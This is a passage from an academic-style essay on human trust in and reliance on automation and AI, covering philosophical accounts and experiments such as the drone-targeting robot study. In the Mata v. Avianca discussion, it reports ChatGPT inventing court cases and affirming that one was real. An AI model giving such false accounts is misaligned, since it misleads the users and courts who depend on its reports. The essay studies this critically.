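It can also be a mistake to assume that her trust hasn't changed because her behaviour hasn't. If p(self) is 0.60 and the work takes no effort, she will follow an aid that she thinks is right 95% of the time, and she will still follow it after several errors have lowered her estimate to 65%. Trust in the evacuation robot may also have fallen without changing behaviour.

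Even an observer who knows everything on the right-hand side of the rule learns little from one decision. In the third case, the observer could infer that she thinks the aid's accuracy is above 65%, but not whether she thinks it is 70% or 99%.

The cost c might also help explain the behavior of Patton's students. Those who had started by hand may have learned how tedious it was to watch trucks fill up, and so valued the alert more without trusting it more. Patton did not measure the cost in this way, so this is only a possible reading.

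The rule's main limitation is that it treats trust as a belief about accuracy. Lee and See hold that such beliefs come before trust, which is an evaluation that people feel as well as think. A patient may believe that a symptom checker is right 70% of the time but still distrust it because its maker sells the medicines it recommends. The rule cannot distinguish her from a patient who gives the same estimate but doesn't have that worry.

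The simple rule also treats all mistakes as equally bad. A doctor may accept a suggestion to order an extra scan but check a suggestion that no scan is necessary, even though she thinks both are equally likely to be right, because a missed tumour would harm the patient far more than an unnecessary scan. Mayer and colleagues' comparison of trust with perceived risk allows for this difference.

### When trust and use come apart

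In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review how research on AI has treated these distinctions. They separate whether a system deserves trust, whether people think it does, whether people trust it, and whether they behave as if they do. Making a system more reliable does not guarantee that its users will notice, and the evidence is mixed on whether making it easier to interpret leads people to trust it.

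The classic model suggests that people who think a system is trustworthy will trust it and then use it. Everett and colleagues find exceptions in both directions. Many studies describe people who say they trust an AI system but don't use it, perhaps because they are anxious about new technology or think the risk is high. The model can easily account for these people because it already includes the possibility that perceived risk prevents trust from leading to action.

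Researchers have paid less attention to people who distrust AI but act on its advice. In one cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted AI advisers on moral questions less than human advisers, but they changed their judgments by similar amounts after hearing from either. Everett and colleagues conclude that people can use AI without trusting it, and that policymakers should not treat its use as evidence that the public trusts or accepts it.

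The study of moral advice is an imperfect example of reliance without trust, because a person can find an argument convincing no matter who makes it, just as she might accept a proof from a mathematician she dislikes. Everett and colleagues point out that many researchers would call a change of judgment persuasion rather than a sign of trust.

Their use of "trusting behaviour" is not quite consistent. They define it as behaviour that reflects a trusting attitude, but also describe people who regard AI as untrustworthy and "still engage in trusting behaviour". By their definition, this behaviour would not be trusting. Calling it "following" avoids the problem.

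In another of their examples, people use a system for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. In a die-rolling task, people behaved more dishonestly when they could delegate the decision to an algorithm whose workings they couldn't see. Everett and colleagues suggest that delegation may let people deny responsibility for what the system does. Someone who delegates for that reason might still trust the algorithm in Lee and See's sense, because she expects it to help her reach her goal of making money without blame. A researcher who asked her only whether the algorithm was accurate would miss that kind of trust.

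People also mean more by trust than an expectation of accuracy. Everett and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for systems such as Google Maps, while morality was the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones. People would not necessarily trust a drone more if it hit its targets more reliably.

### Problems of measurement

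To test whether perceived trustworthiness leads to trust, researchers need to measure the two separately. Many questionnaires combine answers about whether people trust a system and whether they think it is reliable into one score. Everett and colleagues think it may be neither possible nor desirable to separate the two completely. But if a trust scale includes questions about reliability, a finding that people who consider the system reliable also "trust" it will be partly circular.

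Economists often study trust with a game in which one player receives money and decides how much to send to another. The experimenter usually triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Sending money is supposed to show trust, and returning it trustworthiness. Some researchers have used an AI system as the second player.

Everett and colleagues doubt that the game carries over well to AI, because an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does. A human partner who returns half the money gives up something she could have kept, and the first player is vulnerable to that temptation. If the partner is a program, the first player may instead be guessing what its designers told it to do, or may send everything in the belief that a computer has no use for money. In either case, a researcher learns little about whether the first player would accept the program's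 advice on a diagnosis.

Some philosophers think that people can only rely on AI, as they rely on a chair, because trust requires a party who can be moved by goodwill or respond to a commitment. Everett and colleagues answer that people may treat AI as something they can trust even if these philosophers are right. In one study, participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This is a reasonable defence of studying the attitude, although people who say they trust an AI may not mean what they mean when they say they trust a friend.

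### What the view predicts

If trust leads to reliance, it should also account for much of the effect that a system's reliability has on reliance. Suppose researchers give one group an aid that is right 60% of the time and another group an aid that is right 90% of the time, and the second group relies on its aid more. On this view, the second group should trust its aid more because it is more accurate, and that extra trust should produce much of the extra reliance. Statisticians would then call trust a mediator.

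To test this, the researchers can compare people from the two groups who report the same trust. If the whole effect passes through trust, these people should rely on their aids about equally. If those with the better aid still rely on it more, its reliability must also affect them in another way, such as through a habit of accepting answers that have usually worked. Lee and See do not require trust to explain everything, so their account would still hold if only part of the effect passed through trust. It would be hard to reconcile with a finding that none of the effect did.

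The account also predicts that reliance can change while trust stays the same, if a person loses self-confidence or the work becomes harder. This prediction is useful only if trust and self-confidence can change independently. Patton cites an experiment by Moray and colleagues in which the automation's reliability affected trust but not self-confidence, and several studies that found trust to be a mediator. Evidence of mediation is most convincing when people rate their trust before deciding whether to rely on the system, because the decision cannot then have affected the rating.

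## The view that trust is a lack of questioning and may not be felt

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen holds that a person trusts something when she has stopped asking whether it will do its job, and that she may not notice she has stopped. An experienced climber can trust her rope completely without having any thought or feeling about it. Researchers who ask people to rate their trust before a decision assume that people have an attitude they can report, and Nguyen's view gives a reason to doubt this.

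Nguyen offers this as one form of trust, alongside the trust between people that philosophers usually study. Philosophers disagree about whether trust between people is a belief, a feeling or a stance, but many think that nobody can trust a machine. If they are right, the volunteers in the smoke-filled hallway could have relied on their robot but not trusted it.

### Betrayal and disappointment

The distinction behind this claim comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, who argued in 1986 that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. Nguyen illustrates it with a colleague who walks past a lecturer's door every day at five to twelve, so she starts using him as her signal to leave for class. If he stays home one day, she may be late and disappointed, but she has no complaint against him. If he had promised to knock and didn't, she could feel betrayed.

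Baier thought that a person who trusts someone relies on their goodwill, as distinct from "their dependable habits" (quoted in Lahno, 2004, *Three Aspects of Interpersonal Trust*). Lahno adds the example of a burglar who relies on the local policeman's incompetence. The burglar may be very confident, but we would not normally say that he trusts the policeman.

Goodwill turned out to be a poor test of trust. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor only because of the doctor's professionalism. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Later philosophers therefore looked for something else that distinguishes trust from reliance.

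### A belief, a feeling or a stance

In Richard Holton's best-known example, a person in a drama exercise closes her eyes and falls backwards into the arms of the group. Holton thinks she can decide to trust them even if she is quite unsure that they will catch her. On his account, she trusts them if she relies on them, treats them as responsible for what they do, and is ready to feel betrayed if they drop her. He calls this way of regarding people the participant stance.

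Hieronymi (2008), in *The Reasons of Trust*, replies that someone who falls in spite of her doubts has only entrusted herself to the group, and that full trust requires believing they will catch her. In Hieronymi's example, a man and a woman have agreed to meet for dinner. She learns that his friends are celebrating elsewhere that evening, doubts that he will come, and goes to the restaurant anyway. When he arrives and hears about this, her doubt may bother him more than her decision to come impresses him.

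People sometimes seem to trust someone without believing that the person is reliable. Parents may lend the car to an unreliable teenager in the hope that this will make him more responsible. Hieronymi can call this entrusting rather than trusting, but other philosophers think it shows that trust does not require belief.

Arnon Keren also thinks trust involves a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Keren adds that a trusting person treats her reasons for trust as reasons against taking precautions, such as monitoring the other person or weighing the evidence about him. This would explain why trusting people are slow to respond to signs that they are wrong.

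Karen Jones explains the same slowness by treating trust as a feeling. In her 1996 account, trust is optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, together with the expectation that he will be moved by the thought that someone is counting on him. Like anger, this optimism directs attention to whatever justifies it, so a daughter who trusts her mother notices reasons to trust her. Jones can also explain why people sometimes distrust a person they believe to be trustworthy, since feelings do not always follow beliefs.

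Katherine Hawley's account, like Holton's, does not require the trusted person to have any particular motive, but it does require the person who trusts to believe something. To trust someone to do something, one must believe that she has a commitment to do it and rely on her to meet that commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives Hawley's example of a woman who always brings too much lunch and lets a colleague eat the leftovers. The colleague merely relies on her for food. If they have made plans to eat together, he can trust her to bring the food, and could expect an apology if she forgot.

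These accounts would differ about the nurse at the fifth case if a human consultant had advised her. Suppose she was unsure of his diagnosis but accepted it anyway. Holton could say that she decided to trust him, while Hieronymi would say that she entrusted the patient to him without fully trusting him. Jones's answer would depend on whether she felt optimistic about him.

### Whether machines can only be relied on

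Holton and Jones agree more closely about machines, such as the language model that the nurse's advice came from. Holton says that we are disappointed but not betrayed when a machine lets us down. Jones says that only things with wills can be trusted, which rules out her old car, although she allows for artificial agents. Hawley thinks it would be inappropriate to feel betrayed by a shelf that collapses under a vase.

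Other philosophers extend this argument to AI, which has no goodwill or commitments either. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) objects that philosophers have no agreed definition of trust between people, so trust between people is a weak starting point for deciding whether people can trust machines.

Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, argues that trust in a machine cannot be explained entirely as trust in the people who built and maintain it. A driver who turns the key relies on the ignition to fire, and no employee of the manufacturer performs that action. Nguyen similarly argues that a climber cannot tell from the manufacturer's good intentions whether a particular rope will still hold after years of use. One participant in the maze experiments seems to have made the same distinction, trusting the robot's programmers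 but not the robot.

Nickel's positive argument starts from anger. Someone who bets on heads has no good reason to be angry with a coin that comes down tails, even if he staked a lot on it. He may reasonably be annoyed with a coin that a vending machine won't register, because it is supposed to work. If he had merely predicted that it would work, he should be puzzled when it doesn't. Nickel concludes that people feel entitled to an artifact's performance, and that this feeling distinguishes trust from a judgment of reliability. He tries to show that people have this attitude, but leaves open whether it is ultimately legitimate.

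Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, treats the dispute as partly a choice about how to use the word "trust". Either meaning will do if everyone knows which one is in use. But he points out that people who restrict trust to agents also restrict distrust. A patient who is suspicious of a diagnostic system could then call it unreliable but, strictly speaking, could not say she distrusts it.

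Automation researchers took their definition of trust from Lee and See, and it explicitly includes machines, so their experiments do not depend on settling this question. The question matters more when someone applies an argument about trust in people to AI without checking that it still works. For example, a person who feels betrayed by a friend may be owed an apology, but it doesn't follow that a language model would owe her one.

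### To trust is to stop asking

Nguyen accepts Baier's test for trust, that it can be betrayed, but thinks that trust in ropes and phones can pass it. To trust a rope to hold is to have "an attitude of not questioning" that it will hold. A climber with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that the rope will hold and to turn aside questions about whether she should accept this.

Nguyen takes this structure from Holton's work on willpower. A person who resolves to give up smoking intends to stop and also intends not to let cravings change her mind. Trust works in a similar way, though it need not begin with a decision. Someone who trusts the sidewalk does not start testing each step because one slab is uneven, but a strong enough reason, such as an earthquake, can make her do so. Trust can also be more or less firm, and it is usually limited to a particular function, as when someone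 trusts her doctor about medicine but not about jazz.

Nguyen argues that people need this unquestioning attitude because they cannot keep checking everything they depend on. Nguyen goes wherever an online calendar lists the next appointment, and assumes there is no appointment when the calendar shows none. A person who questioned each time whether the calendar had synchronised properly would lose much of the benefit of having it.

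A person can therefore rely on something without trusting it. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes puts her weight on the ground, but examines it before every step. Nguyen, following Hawley, also describes a neutral state between trust and distrust, called non-trust. On an average hiking path, Nguyen may walk for a while without thinking about the ground, but starts looking at it as soon as the path gets bumpy.

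Nguyen and Hieronymi disagree about whether a beginning climber can fully trust her rope while still worrying about it. She may have read that modern ropes do not break in normal use, and believe it, but still be full of worries halfway up the wall. Hieronymi allows that someone who fully trusts may feel fear, as long as she regards the fear as irrational. Nguyen thinks a beginner who cannot put her worries aside does not yet fully trust the rope. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has beginners like this jump off a little above their last anchor again and again until they are bored, then do the same from higher up. Their belief about the rope may hardly change, but they stop questioning the rope.

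The hardest part of the account to accept is that an object can betray a person. Nguyen's explanation is that people build some objects into the way they think and act, so when one fails, it is a little like being let down by their own memory or hands. Nguyen would be annoyed with a bookshelf that collapsed, but would react more sharply if a car's steering failed. This also explains why people rarely talk of being betrayed by the weather, since they do not try to make it part of what they do. It may help explain the finding, cited by Everett and colleagues, that people speak naturally of trusting AI but not the moon.

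Critics can reply that "betrayed by the ground" is only a metaphor. Nguyen quotes people who use such language after earthquakes and wars, and suggests that philosophers find it odd because they have mostly led comfortable lives. The quotations show that people talk this way, but not that they mean the same thing as when they say a friend betrayed them. Nguyen's description of how people use a rope or a calendar could be right even if "betrayal" is too strong a word for what happens when such things fail.

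### Trust that nobody notices

Nguyen stopped trusting other drivers after one swerved across a narrow road and hit Nguyen's car head-on. Nguyen had not realised how much trust there had been until it was gone. Nguyen still relied on other drivers just as much and had the same opinion of the average driver's goodwill, but could no longer drive without suspicion.

A researcher who asked Nguyen about other drivers before and after the accident might have heard the same answers and concluded that nothing had changed. Nguyen's account is one person's recollection, and people can misremember how they felt before a crash. But it shows how trust might change even if a person's stated opinion and what they rely on stay the same.

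If settled trust often has no feeling of its own, people may notice it mainly when something threatens it. Nguyen draws on Thomas Simpson, who argues that people rarely talk about trust until it is in danger. The cases that come to mind most easily, such as a nervous person about to fall backwards in a drama class, may therefore be poor examples of ordinary trust. Someone who says she feels nothing about her satnav might trust it completely.

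A driver who feels nothing about her satnav may trust it, or she may have no attitude towards it at all. An account that counted every lack of feeling as hidden trust would be impossible to test. Nguyen's account can be tested because it implies that a trusting person will ignore small reasons for doubt and react sharply if the thing fails. The sharp reaction is weaker evidence of trust, because a driver who had never thought about her satnav might also be shocked to find herself in a field.

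Asking people about their trust might disturb it. Nguyen's example of Esi, who studies the fallibility of memory, suggests that general questions need not do this. Esi often doubts human memory, including her own, but she still trusts it if she accepts what she remembers about breakfast without question. Similarly, someone could give a system a low rating in general and still accept each of its answers without hesitation. A question about one recommendation is riskier because it invites people to doubt something they had accepted without question.

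### People who have no chance to question

People may not question a system for reasons other than trust, such as being too busy or not knowing that it can fail. If trust were simply the absence of questions, the man in the borrowed car would count as trusting his satnav if heavy traffic kept him from questioning it, and so would any nurse who had no time to question the language model.

Nguyen's definition does not have this result, because it depends on what a person is disposed to do. The man in traffic accepts the arrow, but he may not be disposed to resist questions about it. If he would start to question it as soon as the road cleared and the route looked slightly odd, he does not trust it under this definition. Viehoff describes a related definition, called simple trust, in which a person plans to rely on a system without looking for more information about it. A nurse who meant to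 check the recommendation but ran out of time had no such plan, so this was not simple trust.

Giving people more time would help to tell these cases apart, but it is not enough, because a driver with no trust in the satnav may still not question it on an ordinary route. The test also needs a small reason for doubt, since a strong one would make even a trusting driver ask questions. The table shows what Nguyen's account implies if the small reason is an unexpected turn and the strong one is a sign that the road ahead is closed. "Yes" means that the driver questions the route.

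| Driver's attitude to the satnav | No time to think | Time, ordinary route | Time, unexpected turn | Time, road closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | No | No | No | Yes |
| Non-trust | No | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| Distrust | Little or none | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only an unexpected turn clearly separates drivers who trust a satnav from those who don't. In practice, it is hard to choose a turn that gives drivers the right amount of reason to question the route. A turn that looks slightly odd to a visitor may look plainly wrong to a local driver, who might question the route even if she trusts the satnav just as much.

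Someone who follows a system just to get a task over with may also fail to meet the first part of Nguyen's definition. For example, a clinician might click "accept" without accepting that the system's diagnosis is right. If a colleague asked her a moment later what was wrong with the patient, she might say she had no idea.

Ignorance is harder to separate from trust. Nguyen's clearest example of naive trust is a toddler who eats whatever his parent hands him, without reasons or hesitation. The toddler is hardly turning aside questions about his parent's reliability, because he probably cannot think of them. Either the second part of the definition is too strict to include him, or it must cover people who never raise the question. If it covers them, trust becomes harder to distinguish from not having thought about something.

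For adults, Nguyen can at least separate what trust is from how it began. The tourist who has never seen a satnav fail may be disposed to accept its directions and ignore small oddities. If so, she trusts it, and her ignorance helps to explain why. But if she would start checking the route as soon as a friend mentioned that satnavs make mistakes, she never had much resistance to questions, and she was relying on the satnav out of ignorance more than trust.

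A heavy workload could also lead to trust over time. Suppose a nurse is too busy to check a system's recommendations for six months and nothing seems to go wrong. On a quiet night shift, she might have time to check and still not do it, because she no longer thinks of the recommendations as something to check. By then Nguyen would have reason to say that she trusts the system, although at first she didn't check because she lacked time.

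Nguyen also says little about why a person sets questions aside. The participants in the pet-feeding experiment who wanted another day in the jungle had a motive not to question the robot. If they pushed their doubts away and accepted that the cat would be fed, they trusted the robot in Nguyen's sense, even if they did so for convenience. Giving them more time would not have made them question it, so the test cannot distinguish wishful thinking from trust based on a good record.

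### Whether a person can monitor what she trusts

Checking on someone seems to be the opposite of not questioning them, and many philosophers think it weakens trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who trusts a man to drive straight home after work but secretly follows him all the way to make sure. By the end of the trip, it is hard to say that she trusts him.

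Other precautions seem compatible with trust. Parents who lend their car to a teenager may buy extra insurance and still trust him. J. Adam Carter explains the difference by the purpose of the precaution. Following the teenager as he drives reduces the chance that he will betray the trust, whereas insurance only reduces the damage if something goes wrong. Similarly, a hospital that keeps paper records in case its diagnostic system fails need not distrust the system.

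Whether monitoring a system is compatible with trusting it depends partly on the account of trust. Under Lee and See's definition, the two are compatible. A pilot can expect the autopilot to hold altitude and still glance at the altimeter, because an expectation need not be certain. On Ferrario's account, trust is a property of reliance that comes in degrees, and spending less effort on monitoring is one way to trust more. A person who checks one answer in ten would then trust a system more than someone who checks every second answer, if other things, including workload, were equal. A person may check only one answer in ten because she has no time to check more.

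For Nguyen, it matters why the pilot looks at the altimeter. If she looks because she wonders whether the autopilot is working, she does not fully trust it at that moment, although one such doubt would not end her general trust. If she looks because the procedure requires it and the question never crosses her mind, she may trust it completely. An observer would count the same number of glances in both cases. Viehoff cites Gordon's examples of people who seem to trust others while monitoring them, and suggests that these examples are a problem for accounts like Nguyen's. They are less of a problem if the monitoring is routine than if the person has doubts about the particular case.

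Nguyen also accepts that people can question something first and trust it afterwards. A climber can inspect an old rope on the ground, decide it is sound, and then climb without thinking about it. Similarly, a doctor could compare a sample of a system's recommendations with the correct diagnoses every month, learn roughly how often and where it fails, and accept the rest without questioning each one. Her unquestioning trust wouldn't be blind, because she would know roughly how well the system performs.

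## Following from uncertainty, ignorance or social pressure

A doctor who compares a sample of a machine's recommendations with the correct diagnoses every month knows how reliable they are. Most people who take a machine's advice have no such record. Some also have no answer of their own to compare it with, and may accept the advice only because they have nothing better.

Mahmoodi, Nili and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*, describe confidence as a key factor in whether people keep an opinion or change it. The less confident they are at first, the more likely they are to change their minds. Suppose someone has two possible answers and no idea which is right. If she simply compares her own chance of being right with the adviser's, she should follow any adviser she thinks is right even slightly more than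 half the time, so following the advice doesn't show that she trusts the adviser much.

### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put people in roughly this position. Participants imagined sending an armed drone to 12 destinations. At each one they saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, four marked with a symbol for enemy fighters and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot agreed or disagreed with them. They then answered again, rated their confidence again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

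The robot told participants that it could process such images but might make mistakes. In fact, it could not process images. It disagreed with half of each person's answers, whether they were right or wrong. The researchers never told participants which answers were correct. To make participants take the decisions seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike.

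| | Experiment 1 (135 students) | Experiment 2 (423 people online) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Participants' first answers were usually right, so a robot that disagreed at random was usually disagreeing with a right answer. If people in the first experiment had given up right and wrong answers equally often, their accuracy after a disagreement would have fallen to about 46%. It fell only to 53.8% because they kept right answers more often than wrong ones. The accuracy figure for the second experiment is harder to explain. The same calculation gives about 45%, and Holbrook and colleagues report that people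 again kept right answers more often, so accuracy should have been above 45%. The discrepancy does not affect the finding that people changed about two thirds of their answers.

People who changed their answers when the robot disagreed were less sure to begin with. In the first experiment, their initial confidence averaged 49, compared with 66 when people kept their answers. The second experiment gave almost the same figures. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that uncertainty made people more inclined to trust the robot. But the confidence ratings show only that uncertainty made people more likely to follow it, which can happen even if their opinion of the robot is no different.

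### Whether this was overtrust

Holbrook and colleagues cite Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, but the three results they treat as signs of trust are changed answers, changed decisions about firing, and changed confidence. The first two show that people followed the robot, while the change in confidence could be better evidence of what they thought of it. Someone who changes her answer because she thinks the robot saw better should be surer of the new answer than she was of the old one. When people switched, their confidence hardly moved in the first experiment (from 48.9 to 48.4) and rose by only four points in the second. When the robot agreed with them, it rose by 16 points in both experiments. Most people who switched seem to have been about as unsure afterwards as before.

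The participants' ratings of the robot are better evidence of trust. After the last trial, they rated its intelligence on scales such as "incompetent" to "competent", with averages around four out of five. People who gave higher ratings changed their answers more often. In the second experiment, participants also rated how well they and the robot could do the task, from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). They gave the robot 3.78 and themselves 2.85 on average, and those who rated the robot further above themselves were more likely to change their answers. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people changed their minds at least partly because they believed the robot was competent.

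That seems partly right, but participants gave these ratings after 12 trials, and someone who had just deferred to the robot six times had a reason to describe it as able. The gap between the two ratings also combines a good opinion of the robot with a poor opinion of oneself. A participant who gave the robot a 3 and herself a 2 was expressing self-doubt more than admiration for the robot.

Participants who thought the robot was good at the task overtrusted it in Lee and See's sense, because it had no ability at all. But it would be unfair to say they should have known better. Twelve trials could hardly have shown them that the robot was faulty, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest they might have worked this out from the frequent disagreements. If a person is right 70% of the time and a robot 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 62% of trials, or seven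 or eight out of 12, so six agreements would not have looked strange.

The experiments also had no group that received the same advice from a source they knew to be random, such as a coin flip. If unsure people changed a fifth of their answers when a coin flip gave the opposite answer, some of the switching in the drone task would have been due to uncertainty alone.

Uncertainty about the answer does not explain every case in which people follow automated advice. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) report an experiment with real payments in which people followed an AI's advice even when it contradicted both the other information they had and their own assessment. This often cost them money and sometimes harmed third parties. Klingbeil and colleagues found that merely knowing the advice came from an AI led people to follow it too much. Uncertainty would give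 people a reason to take advice from any source, so the effect of the AI label suggests that their opinion of AI mattered too.

### Harder tasks

If people follow an aid because they are unsure, they should follow it more when a task is harder. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes two opposing effects of difficulty. A harder task makes people feel they need help, sometimes so much that they defer to an aid when they would do better without it. Wickens and Dixon (2007) compared this to hanging on to a "concrete life preserver". But aids also make more mistakes on harder tasks, and people who notice the mistakes may stop following the aid.

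Pharmer and colleagues expected the first effect to be stronger. They asked 56 psychology students to steer an on-screen ship to avoid colliding with another, with an aid that recommended turning left or right. The students received a score after each attempt. The problems were harder when the ships were going to pass so close together that the safer turn was hard to see.

| Problems | Advice that was wrong | Advice that students followed |
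|---|---|---|
| Easy (9) | 0% | 80.6% |
| Medium (11) | 27% | 73.4% |
| Hard (12) | 41% | 64.3% |

Students followed the aid less on harder problems. Pharmer and colleagues infer that the aid's mistakes lowered the students' trust, and add that the students may also have overestimated their own ability on these problems. The researchers asked about trust only once, at the end of the session, so they could not tell whether it was lower during hard problems than easy ones.

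Coincidental agreement is another possible explanation. The students did not give their own answer before seeing the advice, so a student who happened to turn the same way as the aid counted as following it. Suppose one student never reads the advice and chooses the right direction on 85% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones. She will match the aid on 85% of the easy problems, where it is always right, but on only about 52% of the hard ones, where it is often wrong. Her apparent compliance drops by about 33 percentage points although the aid has no influence on her.

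The real students followed the hard advice rather often compared with this imaginary one. Her percentages are invented, so the comparison does not show that Wickens and Dixon were right, but the experiment is not strong evidence against them either.

A cleaner test would change how hard people think a task is without changing the task. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes such an experiment by Schwark and colleagues, in which people searched images for targets. They were more likely to use an automated aid when the researchers labelled the search difficult, regardless of how difficult it was. The label gave them no new reason to think well of the aid, so they probably used it because they expected to need help. But when the searches labelled difficult also carried a larger reward, people tended to rely more on themselves. People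 who doubt their ability may still want to make important decisions themselves.

In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues had 36 students sort shapes into two categories with an aid that was right 82% of the time, one that was right 50% of the time, or no aid. They excluded four students from the analysis for being wrong more than half the time when the better aid gave bad advice on difficult shapes, which they took as a sign that the four were not engaged in the task. Some of the four may not have been engaged, but others may have been trying hard, had no idea what the shape was, and sensibly followed an aid that was usually right. If so, the analysis left out the students whose uncertainty most influenced their answers.

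### The lawyer who did not know

People can also follow a system with complete confidence because they do not know that it can fail. A well-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, Roberto Mata's injury lawsuit against an airline. In 2023, his lawyers filed a brief in a federal court in New York citing several court decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT.

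Schwartz told the court that he had thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine and had not known it could make up cases. When he could not find one of the decisions elsewhere, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. A careful lawyer would watch for irrelevant or outdated cases from a search engine, but it would not return a case that no court ever decided. Schwartz may have known about the errors legal databases make and wrongly assumed that ChatGPT would make the same ones.

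He once asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes. This check could reassure only someone who already believed that the program was looking things up.

The judge, P. Kevin Castel, did not accept ignorance as a full explanation. The airline's lawyers had told the court they could not find the cases, yet Mata's lawyers stood by the cases for weeks afterwards. Castel found that Mata's lawyers had consciously avoided learning the truth and had made misleading statements, and he fined them and their firm $5,000. If he was right, ignorance better explains why Schwartz first used the cases than why he kept defending them.

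After *Mata* made headlines around the world, it became harder for a lawyer to say that he had never heard of invented citations, but they kept appearing. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, and it passed 500 entries before the end of 2025. Many of the people in it were representing themselves, so some may have been as ignorant as Schwartz said he was.

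Other lawyers had less excuse. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case after one of them added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Their firm had already warned its lawyers about this danger, so ignorance that AI can invent cases is not a plausible explanation, and another warning would probably have achieved little. The database includes only people whose mistakes were caught, so it cannot show how many lawyers use AI and check its work.

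### Whether an ignorant follower trusts

If Schwartz had no idea when he wrote the first brief that ChatGPT could invent a case, it is not obvious whether he trusted it blindly or did not trust it at all.

The argument that Schwartz did not trust it starts from risk. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and it is hard to see how anyone can be willing to run a risk he has never heard of. A patient who takes a pill without hesitation still cannot consent to a side effect that nobody has mentioned. Lee and See likewise speak of trust in situations of uncertainty. Schwartz was presumably uncertain whether the judge would find his cases persuasive, but not whether they existed.

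On the other hand, a situation can be uncertain and leave a person vulnerable even if he doesn't notice. Schwartz's reputation and his client's claim depended on the citations. He also expected ChatGPT to help him find real decisions, which is the sort of expectation Lee and See describe. If trust required awareness of the risk, Nguyen's toddler, who eats whatever his parent gives him, would not count as trusting, although most of us would say that he trusts completely.

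The second argument seems stronger in Schwartz's case, because he knew he was using ChatGPT and expected something from it. His position fits the usual idea of blind trust. But not everyone who is ignorant about a system trusts it. Suppose a hospital uses a program to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, and a patient has never heard of it. Her treatment depends on the program, but she has no attitude towards it, so it would be odd to say she trusts it, even blindly.

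Blind trust also covers both people who would check a system's output if they knew it could be wrong and people who know this and still don't check. Judging by his own account, Schwartz would probably have looked up every citation if a colleague had told him that ChatGPT invents cases. Another lawyer may have been told this many times and still not look. A trust rating might not distinguish the two, since both could choose seven out of seven.

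### Guessing how often a system is wrong

Most users now know that AI makes mistakes, but that doesn't mean they know how often. Yet in a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 95.4% of people were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, and about 45% were quite or extremely confident.

Such confidence is weak evidence of knowledge. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* asks users whether their trust matches how well a system performs, and treats the answer as a measure of calibration. It calls this self-assessed calibration because the researchers had no measure of the system's performance. A user who trusts a system too much could still score high, as Schwartz could have on the day he filed the brief.

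In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (2026), more than 1,000 people saw an AI system correct false claims about gun control and then rated its reliability. People who saw a more accurate version of the system rated it higher, but the correlation was weak (0.18). Ratings correlated about as strongly with people's opinions on gun control (0.20), and much more strongly with their general trust in AI (0.56).

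Part of that last figure may arise because the same person gave both ratings and may tend to give high scores. Accuracy would also have had a larger effect if the two systems had differed more. Still, people seem to have judged the system largely by what they thought before using it and by whether it told them what they wanted to hear.

Researchers disagree about whether people generally expect too much of a system or too little. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people overestimate how often language models are right, partly because they are impressed by features such as the length of an answer. Zhang and colleagues review work on more traditional aids and report that people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is. They suggest that people expect a machine to be perfect and overreact when it isn't.

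The two findings may both be right. A person who watches an alarm or a sorting aid can often see it fail, whereas a court case invented by a chatbot may go unnoticed until a judge asks for a copy. What people hear about an aid beforehand also affects how reliable they think it is. In one of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues review, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told each participant, before they managed a simulated warehouse, that their aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. It was right 75% of the time for everyone. The people who had heard 60% or 75% later underestimated its reliability, and those who had heard 90% estimated it more accurately.

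People may make little use of a system's record even when they have just seen it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that tried to draw ten diagrams and failed at one, three or five of them. The participants then saw a summary of the results and bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams. Each success would earn them 50 cents.

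| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Break-even bid if the tool keeps failing at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

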